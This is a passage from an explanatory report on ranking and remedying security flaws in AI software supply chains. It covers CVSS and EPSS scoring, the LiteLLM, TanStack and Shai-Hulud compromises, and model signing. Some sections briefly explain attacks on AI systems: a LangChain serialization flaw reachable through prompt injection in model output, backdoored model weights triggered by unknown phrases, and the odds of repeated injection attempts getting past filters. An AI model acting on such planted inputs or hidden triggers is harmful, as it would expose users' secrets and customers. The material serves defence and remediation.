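| January–March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Choosing 5% at random would have caught about two of the 40, so both scores helped in 2025, and EPSS helped much more. The 2026 result is too small to show which score is better.

Ties explain part of CVSS's weakness. A scale from 0 to 10 with one decimal place has only 101 values. In the 2025 test, 3,743 flaws shared a score of 9.8, but there were only 1,678 places for them, which Martinuz and Ceravolo filled by publication date. With other choices among the tied flaws, CVSS could have caught between three and nine of the 40, still fewer than EPSS. In 2026, CVSS could have caught between one and five, and its narrow lead over EPSS could have disappeared. An organisation that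 ranks by CVSS needs a second rule to separate the many flaws at 9.8, and EPSS is an easy one to add.

The test used CISA's catalogue as its standard, so it would have counted as harmless a flaw like CVE-2026-0769, which attackers used but CISA hadn't listed. Empirical Security's *Performance* uses a broader measure, the attacks the company observes. From January to May 2026, a rule to fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have selected 50.5% of all published flaws and covered 76.8% of the exploited ones. Only 5.1% of the selected flaws were exploited. A threshold of 9 would have selected 14.4% of published flaws but covered only 40.4% of the exploited ones.

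These figures imply that attackers exploited about 3.4% of all published flaws (50.5% × 5.1% ÷ 76.8%). In Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 test, CISA later listed only 0.1%. Most of that difference probably comes from what each source counts. Empirical Security includes renewed attacks on old flaws, while Martinuz and Ceravolo's test counts only new entries in CISA's catalogue. Claims about the "small share" of flaws that matter therefore depend heavily on what is counted.

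Martinuz and Ceravolo tested version 4 of EPSS, which version 5 replaced on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security, which helped create EPSS, compared both versions on the same data. Its *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for version 4 and about 0.025 for random guessing.

A high EPSS threshold would miss most exploited flaws. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) examined all 1,226 flaws then in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws and found that fewer than 20% had ever scored above 50% before CISA listed them. The shop would do better to fix flaws in order of EPSS score, highest first, than to wait for a score to pass 50%.

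### Adding up small chances

Suppose the shop has 203 unfixed flaws. In this invented example, 200 of them each have a 0.1% chance of being exploited in the next month, and the other three each have a 30% chance. If the flaws are independent, the chance that nobody exploits any of them is 0.999²⁰⁰ × 0.7³, or about 28%, so the chance that someone exploits at least one is about 72%.

The basic reason to rank flaws is that fixing the three likely ones lowers that chance to about 18%, while fixing only the other 200 takes far more work and lowers it to about 66%.

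Independence means that exploiting one flaw does not change the chance that someone exploits another. Attackers often break this assumption by using several flaws in the same product. An attacker got into one of VulnCheck's decoy servers through CVE-2025-3248 and used CVE-2026-0769 on it two months later. If the shop's three likely flaws were all in one product, and attackers would exploit either all of them or none, the overall chance of exploitation would be about 43% instead of 72%. But fixing only one or two of the three would not lower that chance, because any flaw left would still have a 30% chance of being exploited.

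The case for fixing only the three likely flaws also depends on the small estimates being right. An error of less than half a percentage point per flaw would make it a poor plan. If the 200 minor flaws each had a 0.5% chance of being exploited, this plan would still leave a 63% chance that someone exploits at least one of them.

An EPSS score estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited anywhere in the world. If the inputs were EPSS scores, the 72% would be the chance that at least one of these flaws is used in an attack somewhere, not the chance of a break-in at the shop. A lower figure than the EPSS score is appropriate for a flaw on a server that outsiders can't reach.

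The shop also has to consider what an attack would cost. The next table uses invented estimates of the chance of a successful attack on the shop itself.

| Flaw | Chance | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Time to fix | Expected loss avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In an isolated test server | 30% | $1,000 | $300 | 30 minutes | $600 |
| In the gateway that holds every provider key | 0.1% | $2,000,000 | $2,000 | 2 hours | $1,000 |

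The gateway should come first, although an attack on it is 300 times less likely. If fixing the gateway took ten hours, the test server would come first, because half an hour of work there would avoid more loss than half an hour on the gateway. The loss estimates will be rough, but even rough estimates are enough to tell a server with nothing on it from one that holds the company's keys.

### What the scores miss in AI components

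Estimating the loss is harder for an agent than for most programs, because much of the damage happens in other systems. Langflow servers often hold keys to databases, cloud accounts and model providers. Reiter and colleagues watched one attacker get into a decoy through CVE-2026-5027 and install a program that collected credentials in about 20 seconds. That vulnerability has a CVSS score of 8.8 whether the server is an empty test copy or holds the keys to a company's whole cloud account. SSVC's question about the mission can account for this difference, but somebody must first list what each agent can reach.

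EPSS also has a problem with new tools because its model is trained on past attacks, and only one Langflow flaw was known to have been exploited before 2026. The score for CVE-2026-0768 was still about 2.3% on 2 September, several days after the first report of exploitation. By then VulnCheck had seen over 360 attempts on its decoys, many of them looking for secret keys, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026). The slow response to news of an attack is more worrying than the low score itself. One such case does not prove that EPSS is badly calibrated, since we would expect attackers to exploit about two in every hundred flaws with that score each month.

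These tools mostly don't cover harmful model behaviour, such as repeating a memorised phone number. Without a CVE identifier, the behaviour has no EPSS score and cannot enter CISA's catalogue. An engineer could fill in a CVSS form for it, but the form has no field for recording that an attack works in 30 of 100 tries.

Two projects try to fill some of these gaps. SecurityWeek's *Meet AIVEX, a New Triage Model Built to Reduce Supply Chain Threat* describes the first, AIVEX, a proposal by the security architect Devashri Datta. An analyst would record whether the component has a safety function, which stage of the AI lifecycle the flaw affects, what real-world harm would follow, and how the deployment changes the chance of an attack. AIVEX would store these answers in an extension of CycloneDX's format for VEX statements, so that other software could use them to recommend fixing the flaw now,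 deferring the fix or monitoring the flaw.

Datta's example compares a flaw scoring 9.8 in an office dashboard with one scoring 5.2 in the sensors of a warehouse robot. Ranking by CVSS puts the dashboard first, although the robot could kill someone. The example shows why the consequences of a flaw matter, but SSVC already covers harm to people, and a company could record the same judgement there. Datta says that the software companies Flexera and Anchore are adopting the method behind AIVEX, and that the CycloneDX group is considering the extension. SecurityWeek reports no test of whether AIVEX leads to better decisions.

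OWASP has gone further towards a numerical score with AIVSS, a system for agents now at version 0.8. An assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each of ten factors, including its autonomy, its tools, its memory and its ability to modify itself. The final score is:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × factors ÷ 10 × threat) × mitigation

The threat value is 1 for a flaw under attack, 0.97 if exploit code exists and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation value runs from 1 for weak protection to 0.67 for strong protection. Suppose one of the shop's tools has a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0, the agent gets four points, and exploit code exists. The agent's abilities add 4 × 0.4 × 0.97 = 1.55, so the final score is 7.6 with weak protection and 5.1 with strong protection.

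The formula can rank a moderate flaw higher if the flaw affects a powerful agent, which CVSS alone would not do. It does little to separate flaws at the top of the list, where ties are worst, because a flaw scored 9.8 can gain at most 0.2 points, however much the agent can do. The formula also requires a CVSS version 4 score, but GCVE's record for CVE-2026-0768 has only a version 3 score. And although OWASP calls the CVSS score a floor, strong protection lowers the shop's flaw below its CVSS score.

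AIVSS has not yet been tested against real attacks. OWASP says the 0.67 is a provisional value that the framework's designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their protections work. Until then, the ten factors are more useful to the shop as a checklist of what its agent can do than as a way to calculate a precise score.

### Rank the flaws or fix everything?

Practitioners disagree about how much ranking is worth doing. FIRST, the international body that publishes CVSS and EPSS, supports concentrating on a small group of flaws. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), FIRST thinks that only a small, steady share of this year's flaws needs fast action and that teams patching live systems can expect a steady workload.

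But even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays steady, a growing total still means more work. At VulnCheck's rate of 1.4%, 66,000 CVEs would include about 920 exploited flaws, and 100,000 would include 1,400. FIRST's advice to plan around the number of products instead of bugs is more convincing. For example, Mozilla's engineers used AI to find and fix 271 bugs for a single release of the Firefox browser, and a company could install all those fixes in one update.

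The best evidence for fixing everything is Capital One's report that about 80% of AI-generated fixes needed no human changes. The summary of the July forum does not give the total number of fixes or the number that later caused problems. Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom told the forum that AI can find a real flaw and still recommend a weak repair.

Attackers can exploit new flaws quickly, which strengthens the case for fixing them without a long assessment. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports that attackers exploited CVE-2026-33017 within 20 hours of its disclosure. VPN Central's *Critical Langflow flaw was exploited within 20 hours* cites the security company Rapid7, which found that the median time from publication to a listing in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days in a year. VulnCheck's median time from publication to first exploitation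 is much longer, at 80 days, probably because it covers a different set of flaws.

Martinuz and Ceravolo's counts agree with Rapid7's. CISA listed 132 of the flaws from their 2025 period within 210 days of publication, including 70 by the end of the seventh day and 92 by the end of the thirtieth. For early 2026, it had listed 27 out of 44 by the seventh day and 33 by the thirtieth. A team that met once a month to rank new flaws would have been too late for many of these, however good its scores were.

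But attackers do not move this quickly on most flaws. CVE-2026-0768 was public for more than seven months before anyone reported an attack, and most flaws never reach CISA's catalogue. Quick automatic updates make sense where a fix takes little work and is easy to reverse. The rest are worth ranking, as long as the team ranks them again whenever an attack is reported.

Automation also leaves fixes for people to review. If AI wrote fixes for all 203 of the invented flaws and Capital One's rate held, engineers would have to review all 203 fixes and change about 41. At 20 minutes each, the reviews alone would take about 68 hours. Someone would still have to decide which fixes to review first. Those for the three flaws with a 30% chance would be a good place to start, unless another flaw could do far more damage.

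## Choosing and carrying out a mitigation

Once the shop's engineers know which problem to address first, they have to choose a remedy. The right remedy for a vulnerability can do harm after a compromise, as LiteLLM's two incidents in October show.

| News | First step | What remains to do | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Install a fixed release, or block access to the flaw until there is one | Check whether anyone used the flaw earlier | Forgetting that a temporary block is temporary |
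| Malicious artefact | Stop every process that uses it | Preserve evidence, rebuild, replace credentials, search for later use | Deleting the file and stopping there |
| Compromised supplier | Stop the affected version and pause updates from that supplier | The same, starting from a release that predates the compromise | Installing the newest release |
| Flaw in weights | Restrict what the model can do | Replace or retrain the model, or accept the risk | Treating a filter as a repair |

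### Remedies for a vulnerability

An update is usually the best remedy because it corrects the flaw instead of blocking one way to reach it. LangChain Core, a library for building applications on language models, had a critical flaw that its developers fixed in December 2025. The library saves its objects as text and labels them with the key `lc`. It did not check whether a user had supplied that key, so an attacker could make ordinary data look like a LangChain object. When the library read the data back, it could build the object and expose secrets from the server's environment. An attacker could plant the data through prompt injection, because a model's response can also contain the key.

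The Hacker News' *Critical LangChain Core Vulnerability Exposes Secrets via Serialization Injection* (2025) lists fixes in version 1.2.5 and, for the older series, in 0.3.81, so many users did not need a major upgrade. By default, the updated library now limits which kinds of object it will rebuild, blocks Jinja2 templates, and no longer loads secrets automatically. An application that relies on one of the old defaults may stop working after the update, and a developer who hurriedly restores them all removes part of the protection.

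An organisation that cannot update yet has weaker options:

- **Switch off the feature.** A LangChain user could turn off automatic loading of secrets in the old version. This removes the worst known result but leaves the flaw.
- **Filter the input.** A gateway could reject messages that contain the `lc` key. The filter would miss the key if the model produced it, so it would have to check the model's responses too.
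- **Isolate the program.** In a container with no secrets and no outgoing connections, an attacker gains much less. Isolation takes more work, but it also limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

Updates can also cause ordinary faults. In July 2026, two LiteLLM releases broke prompt caching for people who ran the coding tool Claude Code through Amazon's Bedrock service. Prompt caching lets a provider reuse text it has already processed. According to LiteLLM, the answers stayed correct, but daily spending rose two- to threefold for the customers who reported the problem. A quick test that the chatbot still answers would have missed this. The shop should therefore watch costs and memory use after an update, and keep the previous version ready.

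Users can fix a vulnerability without installing the newest release. Version 1.83.9 of LiteLLM fixed the flaws Check Point reported, and the project had reached version 1.91.0 by July, so in October users could choose among many fixed releases that had been public for months.

### The LiteLLM compromise as a timeline

The times below are in UTC and come mostly from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

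| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | An employee publishes a master key by accident. Staff remove the file but never revoke the key. |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the key to obtain the GitHub owner's token. At 22:11 the attacker starts jobs that steal two more engineers' tokens, then deletes the records of those jobs. |
| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the repository's protections and points the release process at a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI". |
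| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI. |
| 11:46 | The malicious container images appear. |
| 11:53 | The attacker begins deleting the release records. |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack. |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release. |
| 14:20 | The last Docker Hub tags no longer lead to the malicious image. |
| 23 October | LiteLLM publishes the cause. |

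The key had been public for 136 days before the attacker used it, and revoking it during that time would have closed this route.

Several security companies spotted the malicious release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). But it stayed on PyPI for 104 minutes, 77 of them after Machluf's report. An organisation that received alerts directly from one of those companies could have blocked the release well before PyPI did.

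The security company Wiz put the number of malicious downloads at about 49,000, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). Help Net Security gives LiteLLM's usual total as about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 237,000 in 104 minutes. If that period was typical, about four in five downloads were of other versions, probably because many users had fixed the version they install (pinning). Pinning a container image by tag was less reliable, because the attacker had also moved the tags `latest` and `main-stable` to the malicious image. Pinning to the image's digest, a hash of its contents, would have kept users on the image they had chosen.

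### What LiteLLM's users had to check

Engineers normally check the installed version with `pip show litellm`, but this was dangerous because pip is a Python program and the malware ran whenever Python started. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* relays the company's advice to delete the malicious files from the command shell before running pip. Users had to look for three files in Python's package folder: `cook.pth`, `cook.py` and `sitecustomize.py`. They had to be careful with `sitecustomize.py`, since some organisations have a legitimate file with that name. According to LiteLLM, finding none of these traces did not prove that a machine was clean.

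ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026) reports that the three files were in the LiteLLM package on PyPI but not in the code for the same version on GitHub, so looking at the source code there would not have revealed them.

The shop would have to check its gateway, the review tool that installs LiteLLM indirectly, developers' laptops and the build server. The build server is easy to forget because it may have created a container and deleted it ten minutes later. Network traffic records can help there, because any connection to `litellm.dev`, the attacker's imitation of LiteLLM's address, means that the malware probably ran. The shop cannot tell from the records what the malware took, because it encrypted the data before sending it. The shop has to assume that the attacker has everything the malware could read, including provider keys in the gateway's database.

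A second part of the malware checked a GitHub page every hour for the address of a server from which to fetch more code. Researchers saw only test values on that page before GitHub removed it, according to Ankura (2026). This part may never have fetched any code, but it would be unwise to rely on that, so rebuilding an infected machine is safer than deleting three files.

### The connection with March

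The October and March attacks had different causes, and Ankura notes that nobody has established a link between them. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* (2026) traces the March attack to Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* (2026) describes a chain of thefts by a group called TeamPCP. On 19 March, the group used a token stolen three weeks earlier to alter 76 of the 77 published versions of a Trivy component that runs inside other projects' build systems. On 24 March, it published malicious LiteLLM releases with credentials reportedly taken from LiteLLM's build system. On 27 March, it compromised Telnyx, a communications library, apparently using stolen credentials again.

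The malware behaved similarly in both months. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the malware in one of the two March releases also ran every time Python started. This is a known technique, so the similarity is weak evidence of a common author. A company exposed in both months has to investigate each incident separately, because the files, addresses and versions differ.

In August, the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data from the March theft and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security. If a company had removed the package in March but not replaced its credentials, the archive could have contained keys that still worked.

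### Why removing Tensorlake was not enough

Tensorlake is a cloud platform that runs AI agents in isolated environments. On 8 October 2026, someone published a malicious version (0.5.144) of the package that developers install to use it. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers detected the malicious version after about 11 minutes, and that it was soon unavailable on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

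At its average rate of about 12,000 downloads a week, the package would have been downloaded about 13 times in 11 minutes. Even one download could matter because the malware belongs to a family called Shai-Hulud, which spreads by using a victim's publishing account to release infected versions of the victim's own packages.

The malicious code ran during installation, before anyone used Tensorlake, and outside the platform's isolation. It looked for npm and GitHub tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and the settings of AI tools. Removing the package from npm stopped new infections but did not clean computers that had already installed it. Deleting the package from those computers might not have been enough either. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) describes an earlier Shai-Hulud attack, in May, in which the malware also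 added itself to Claude Code and the editor Visual Studio Code so that it ran each time they opened.

The order of the clean-up mattered because the malware monitored the GitHub tokens it had stolen and, under certain conditions, could erase the user's home directory if the owner revoked one. Mishcon de Reya therefore advises removing the monitoring program before revoking credentials. But the attacker can use a stolen token until it is revoked, and isolating and investigating affected machines before replacing credentials, as Mishcon de Reya also advises, could take days.

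Switching off the infected machine resolves most of this conflict, since a program that isn't running cannot erase anything. The shop could proceed in this order:

1. Find every machine that ran the installation. A token may be on both a laptop and a build server, and revoking it could trigger the malware on whichever machine the shop missed.
2. Disconnect those machines and, where possible, pause them instead of shutting them down, so that the contents of memory survive as evidence. Copy the disks and save any logs that will soon expire.
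3. Revoke the stolen credentials and create new ones from a clean computer.
4. Rebuild the machines from trusted files, without starting the old disks again.
5. Search for signs that someone used the old credentials.

If the first step would take more than a few hours, it is probably better to back up the important files and revoke the tokens anyway. The shop can restore erased files but cannot undo a malicious release that an attacker published in its name.

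### Replacing credentials

Malware on an infected machine can steal new credentials as easily as old ones, so the replacement has to be done from a clean computer. Someone must create the new credential, install it everywhere the old one was used, revoke the old one, and then try to log in with the old one to check that it no longer works. A single test request with LiteLLM's leaked master key would have shown its staff that the key still worked.

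Revoking access may cut off less than an administrator expects. Buildkite, a service that builds and tests software, lets administrators cancel an organisation's OAuth access, the permission that users give to connected programs. According to Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization*, personal API tokens, agent tokens, browser sessions and some older OAuth tokens stay valid. An administrator who took only this step during an attack would leave several other ways in.

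Credentials can also be in users' prompts, which a search for key files would miss. In September, attackers compromised MemOS, a memory system for AI agents, and one of its plug-ins sent them users' prompts. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* relays advice to treat any secret typed into a prompt as stolen. For the shop, prompts would also include customers' messages, so the incident might become a personal data breach.

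The shop should first revoke credentials that can create other credentials, such as a cloud administrator's login or the GitHub owner's token. It should then revoke the provider keys in the gateway, because criminals can use them to run AI models at the shop's expense. A spending limit on each key would cap that loss, even if the shop discovered the theft late. The shop should also look for accounts and keys that its staff did not create, because revoking a stolen credential does not necessarily remove what the attacker made with it.

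### Update at once or wait

A company that installs every release within minutes gets fixes early, but it also risks installing malware before anyone has detected it. Waiting gives other people time to find the bad releases but leaves known flaws open in the meantime.

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of releases are malicious and that others catch 95% of those within three days. Waiting three days to install a release then avoids a 0.095% risk (0.1% × 95%). Suppose also that the release fixes a flaw with a 1% chance of being exploited in the next 30 days, the period that EPSS scores cover. If that chance is spread evenly over the 30 days, waiting three days adds a 0.1% risk. If a malicious release and an exploited flaw would cause equal losses, waiting is therefore worse once the 30-day chance is above about 1%.

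| Chance of exploitation in 30 days | Risk added by waiting | Risk avoided by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.095% | Wait |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.095% | Nearly equal |
| 10% | 1% | 0.095% | Update at once |

A malicious release often does more damage than an exploited flaw, because it starts inside the network with all the access of the program that installed it, while an attacker has to reach a flaw from outside. If the malware would do ten times as much damage, the break-even point rises to 9.5%. The break-even point falls if attackers exploit the flaw quickly. If the losses are equal and half of the 30-day risk comes in the first three days, waiting is worse for any flaw with a 30-day risk above 0.19%.

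The length of the wait matters too. Suppose others catch 90% of malicious releases within one day and 95% within three. Waiting one day avoids a risk of 0.09%, and waiting two more days avoids only another 0.005%. A one-day wait therefore avoids most of the risk that a three-day wait would, and leaves the flaw in place for a third as long. The two extra days are worthwhile only if the flaw has less than a 0.075% chance of being exploited in 30 days.

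Recent cases are consistent with a short wait. All of these happened in 2026.

| Malicious release | Time available |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | About 40 minutes according to LiteLLM, 2 hours 32 minutes according to PyPI |
| elementary-data, a tool for monitoring machine-learning systems | About 12 hours |
| LiteLLM, October | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI, 2 hours 34 minutes on Docker Hub |
| Claude Code extension on the marketplace of Cursor, an AI coding tool | About 11 hours |

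Techzine's *Malicious Python package poses new supply chain threat* (2026) gives the elementary-data figure, and Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* (2026) gives the one for the extension. A one-day wait would have avoided all four. But the list includes only discovered attacks, mostly noisy ones that stole credentials at once. A quiet backdoor could go undetected for longer than any practical waiting period.

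Waiting looks less useful for models. Mir2k's first infected model was on Hugging Face for four days before Malspark's scan, so a user who waited three days could still have downloaded it. Other malicious models have stayed there unnoticed for months.

If everyone waited to install new releases, the bad ones that users now find could go unnoticed, but security companies would still find others. When attackers put cryptocurrency-mining code into the vision library Ultralytics, developers who had installed it noticed the mining in their own applications. Security companies found LiteLLM's October release within minutes by examining new packages themselves, and they would still do so if every customer waited. The risk of everyone waiting is therefore greatest for models and obscure packages, which fewer companies examine.

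There seems to be no standard waiting period. The Japanese company GMO Flatt Security sells a product that holds new PyPI releases for three days, and told ITmedia that the October attack harmed none of the product's users. The timeline is consistent with that claim, though a two-hour wait would have had the same result on PyPI. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) relays advice to pin the last safe version, whereas the usual advice for a vulnerability is to update as soon as possible.

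A sensible rule for the shop would be to wait a day or more before installing routine updates but to install urgent security fixes at once. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, also exempts security updates from its optional delay. An attacker could call a malicious release a security fix, so an engineer should check that a vulnerability record or advisory names that version before installing it. If the shop can switch off the vulnerable feature for a day, it can delay the fix without leaving the flaw exposed.

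### When the flaw is in the weights

A programmer can usually correct a software flaw by changing a few lines and then testing the rest. Model weights can seldom be patched this way because no particular part of the file holds the unwanted behaviour. The publisher can train the model further on better examples, but this may change its other answers and may suppress the behaviour only for the wording in those examples.

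The publisher's correction also reaches users slowly. If the maker of chat-8b released new weights, the shop would have to repeat its own fine-tuning and testing. Anyone with an adapter for the old weights would probably need to train a new one, and distributors of quantized copies would have to remake them.

The shop's choice depends on where the flaw came from:

- **Replace the model.** This is the best remedy if chat-8b itself contains a backdoor. The shop keeps its support conversations and fine-tunes a different base model on them. It should test the replacement for the same flaw, since the two models may have learned from the same data.
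- **Retrain it.** If the planted examples were in the support dataset, the shop can delete them and repeat the fine-tuning. It should start again from chat-8b, because further training of the poisoned model could leave the backdoor in place.
- **Restrict its permissions.** Suppose an unknown phrase makes the chatbot recommend a fraudulent website. The shop can remove every link that doesn't lead to its own site, and the attack fails even if nobody ever discovers the phrase.
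- **Accept the risk.** This may be reasonable if the chatbot occasionally gives a rude answer. Someone should record who accepted the risk and what would reopen the question, such as giving the chatbot a tool that issues refunds.

Restrictions on actions are generally stronger than filters on text. Suppose 30% of prompt injection attempts would succeed without a filter, and a filter stops 95% of those. Each attempt then has a 1.5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰). If the order tool itself blocks access to other customers' orders, the number of attempts no longer matters.

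### What developers do in practice

In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) examined how developers of AI projects deal with security problems. They gathered discussions from Hugging Face and related GitHub projects and used keywords and a trained classifier to find 312,868 that seemed to concern security. They then read a sample of 753 and labelled each problem and each proposed solution.

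| Area | Problems | Solutions | Main kinds of solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 | Safer code, deployment and settings |
| External tools and dependencies | 339 | 289 | Dependency security, security tools, access control |
| Models | 164 | 33 | Safer prompts, content filters |
| Data | 77 | 6 | Anonymisation, guardrails |

The largest group of solutions, with 192 mentions, concerned dependencies. For models, developers mainly changed the prompt or filtered the content, which leaves the weights unchanged.

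The columns do not give a success rate, because one discussion can contain several labels and a solution in one area often deals with a problem in another, as when a change to an application's code limits a model's behaviour. The first row also includes 325 compatibility problems, many of them crashes that few people would call security flaws. Even so, the difference between 289 solutions for 339 dependency problems and six for 77 data problems is too large for these complications to explain easily.

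Nguyen and colleagues link the shortage of solutions to the difficulty of seeing inside models and data. Developers' limited control probably matters too, since many of them use a model that someone else trained on data they have never seen. They can add a filter in an afternoon, but to remove the cause they would need the training data, the computing power and a way to confirm that the retrained model is better. The study selected its projects in January 2025, so it provides little evidence about today's agents, whose permissions give developers more to restrict.

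### Customers of a hosted model

A customer of a hosted model cannot retrain or inspect it. The shop can report a flaw to its provider, check the model's answers before using them and limit the tools the model can use. It can also ask for an earlier version, if the provider still offers one, or switch to a competitor. LiteLLM makes switching technically simple because the gateway can forward the same question to another company's model. The new model may follow the shop's instructions differently, however, so it needs testing before an emergency.

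Cursor had to move work away from a supplier in autumn 2026. It had given Fireworks AI, which ran models for it, a key to some shared storage, and Fireworks exposed the key. An attacker copied records of coding sessions, found working credentials in some of them, and eventually placed a malicious Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026), Cursor deactivated the key, moved its model traffic away from Fireworks, replaced credentials and notified affected users.

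Changing provider stopped further exposure but could not recover the copied records. Most of them dated from 2025, so deleting old records on a schedule would have left far fewer credentials for the attacker to find. The shop could also have old customer conversations it shares with its provider deleted on a schedule, and remove passwords and order details before sending them.

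## What signatures and provenance records prove

Before the shop installs a replacement library or model, its engineers can check who published it and whether anyone has altered it since. A digital signature lets them do this without trusting the site that hosts the file. The file may also come with an attestation, a signed statement about it that records, for example, which build system produced it. Attestations are part of a file's provenance, the record of its origin. A valid attestation doesn't prove that a file is safe. In May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious package versions that all had valid attestations.

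### Signing and checking a model

npm, PyPI and the main specification for signing models all build on Sigstore, an open-source signing system. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, and Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, describe how it works. If the laboratory that made the shop's base model, chat-8b, used Sigstore, the steps would be:

1. **Hash the files.** A program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest.
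2. **Prove an identity.** An engineer logs in with an existing account, or a build system identifies itself. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a short-lived certificate that ties a signing key to that identity.
3. **Sign the manifest.** The program signs the list of hashes with that key.
4. **Enter the signature in a public log.** The log, called Rekor, is append-only, so nobody can quietly remove an entry later.
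5. **Check before loading.** The shop recomputes the hashes, checks the signature, certificate and log entry, and confirms that the identity is the one it expected.

Users can easily forget to check that a file's signer is the publisher they expect. Whoever uploaded the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed it with their own account, and the signature would have been valid. Only a user who required the signer to be OpenAI would have rejected the file.

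Short-lived certificates remove a common problem, because there is no long-term key to leave in a public repository for months, as LiteLLM did with its master key. But an attacker who controls the account or the build system can still get a new certificate. The log then publicly records the attacker's signature, which helps only if somebody watches for unexpected entries.

The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing specification adapts this process to models. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026), the signatures cover the hashes of the files in a model's directory, and signers can use either Sigstore identities or their own keys. A valid signature proves that the files haven't changed since they were signed, but not how the signer trained the model or what data went into it.

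### Four claims that people confuse

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The file is unchanged | Its hash matches an earlier record | The file was already malicious |
| This account published it | A valid signature from the expected identity | An attacker controlled the account |
| This process built it | An attestation from the build system | An attacker's code ran during the build |
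| It is safe | Tests and reviews, never a signature alone | The tests missed something |

The first three claims can all be true of a malicious file. If Mir2k had signed the models that contained a trojan, for example, the signatures would have correctly shown that the files were unchanged and came from Mir2k.

The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades the evidence for the third claim. Build Level 1 requires a basic record of how the package was built. At Level 2, a hosted build platform produces an authenticated record. An impostor who uploads a package with a familiar name cannot get a Level 2 record that names the real project's repository. At Level 3, the platform must also prevent builds from influencing one another or accessing its signing secrets.

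According to SLSA (2026), users at Level 2 trust every developer who can influence the build, while users at Level 3 trust the platform instead. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by using a shared build workflow, so its users also have to trust whoever controls that workflow. Even at Level 3, the software may contain a backdoor that somebody put in the source code, because the platform builds the code as written.

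### Why TanStack's malicious releases passed

TanStack makes popular open-source libraries for web applications. Its *Postmortem* (2026) describes how an attacker proposed a change to one of TanStack's projects on 11 May. An automatic job that measured the size of proposed changes ran the attacker's code, which planted files in a cache, a store of packages that later builds reuse. The attacker withdrew the change two minutes after the cache was saved, but the planted files stayed there.

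Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the release process. The process loaded the poisoned cache, and the attacker's code took a short-lived identity token from the build machine's memory. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the code used such tokens to publish two malicious versions of each of 42 packages.

TanStack used npm's Trusted Publishing, which accepts releases from a named build workflow after verifying the workflow's identity, so the attacker did not need to steal a password or a stored npm key. The malware's attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's build machines. According to SLSA, nobody could have distinguished them from those on genuine releases. A user who required the expected builder, repository and workflow would still have accepted the malware.

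Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity described these attestations as SLSA Level 3. SLSA disputes this, saying that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2 and that a true Level 3 platform would have blocked the poisoned cache. SLSA has an interest in defending its framework, but its Level 3 rules do forbid one build from planting false entries in another's cache, which is how this attack worked. StepSecurity is still right on the broader point that an attestation identifies the pipeline but doesn't show that the pipeline behaved as its owners intended.

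One sign of the attack, the "failure" status of both workflow runs, was outside the attestations. The malware broke TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step and the malware published the packages directly. An alert for any package published during a failed run would have exposed the attack within minutes, but according to SLSA, standard verification tools do not check a run's status. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from outside researchers about half an hour after the first malicious release. It considers itself lucky that the tests broke. A more careful attacker could have left the run looking successful.

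The attestations still helped the investigation by pointing to one repository's release workflow, which made an impostor or a stolen npm password less likely. TanStack identified the two runs responsible, then scanned all 295 of its packages and confirmed that 42 were affected.

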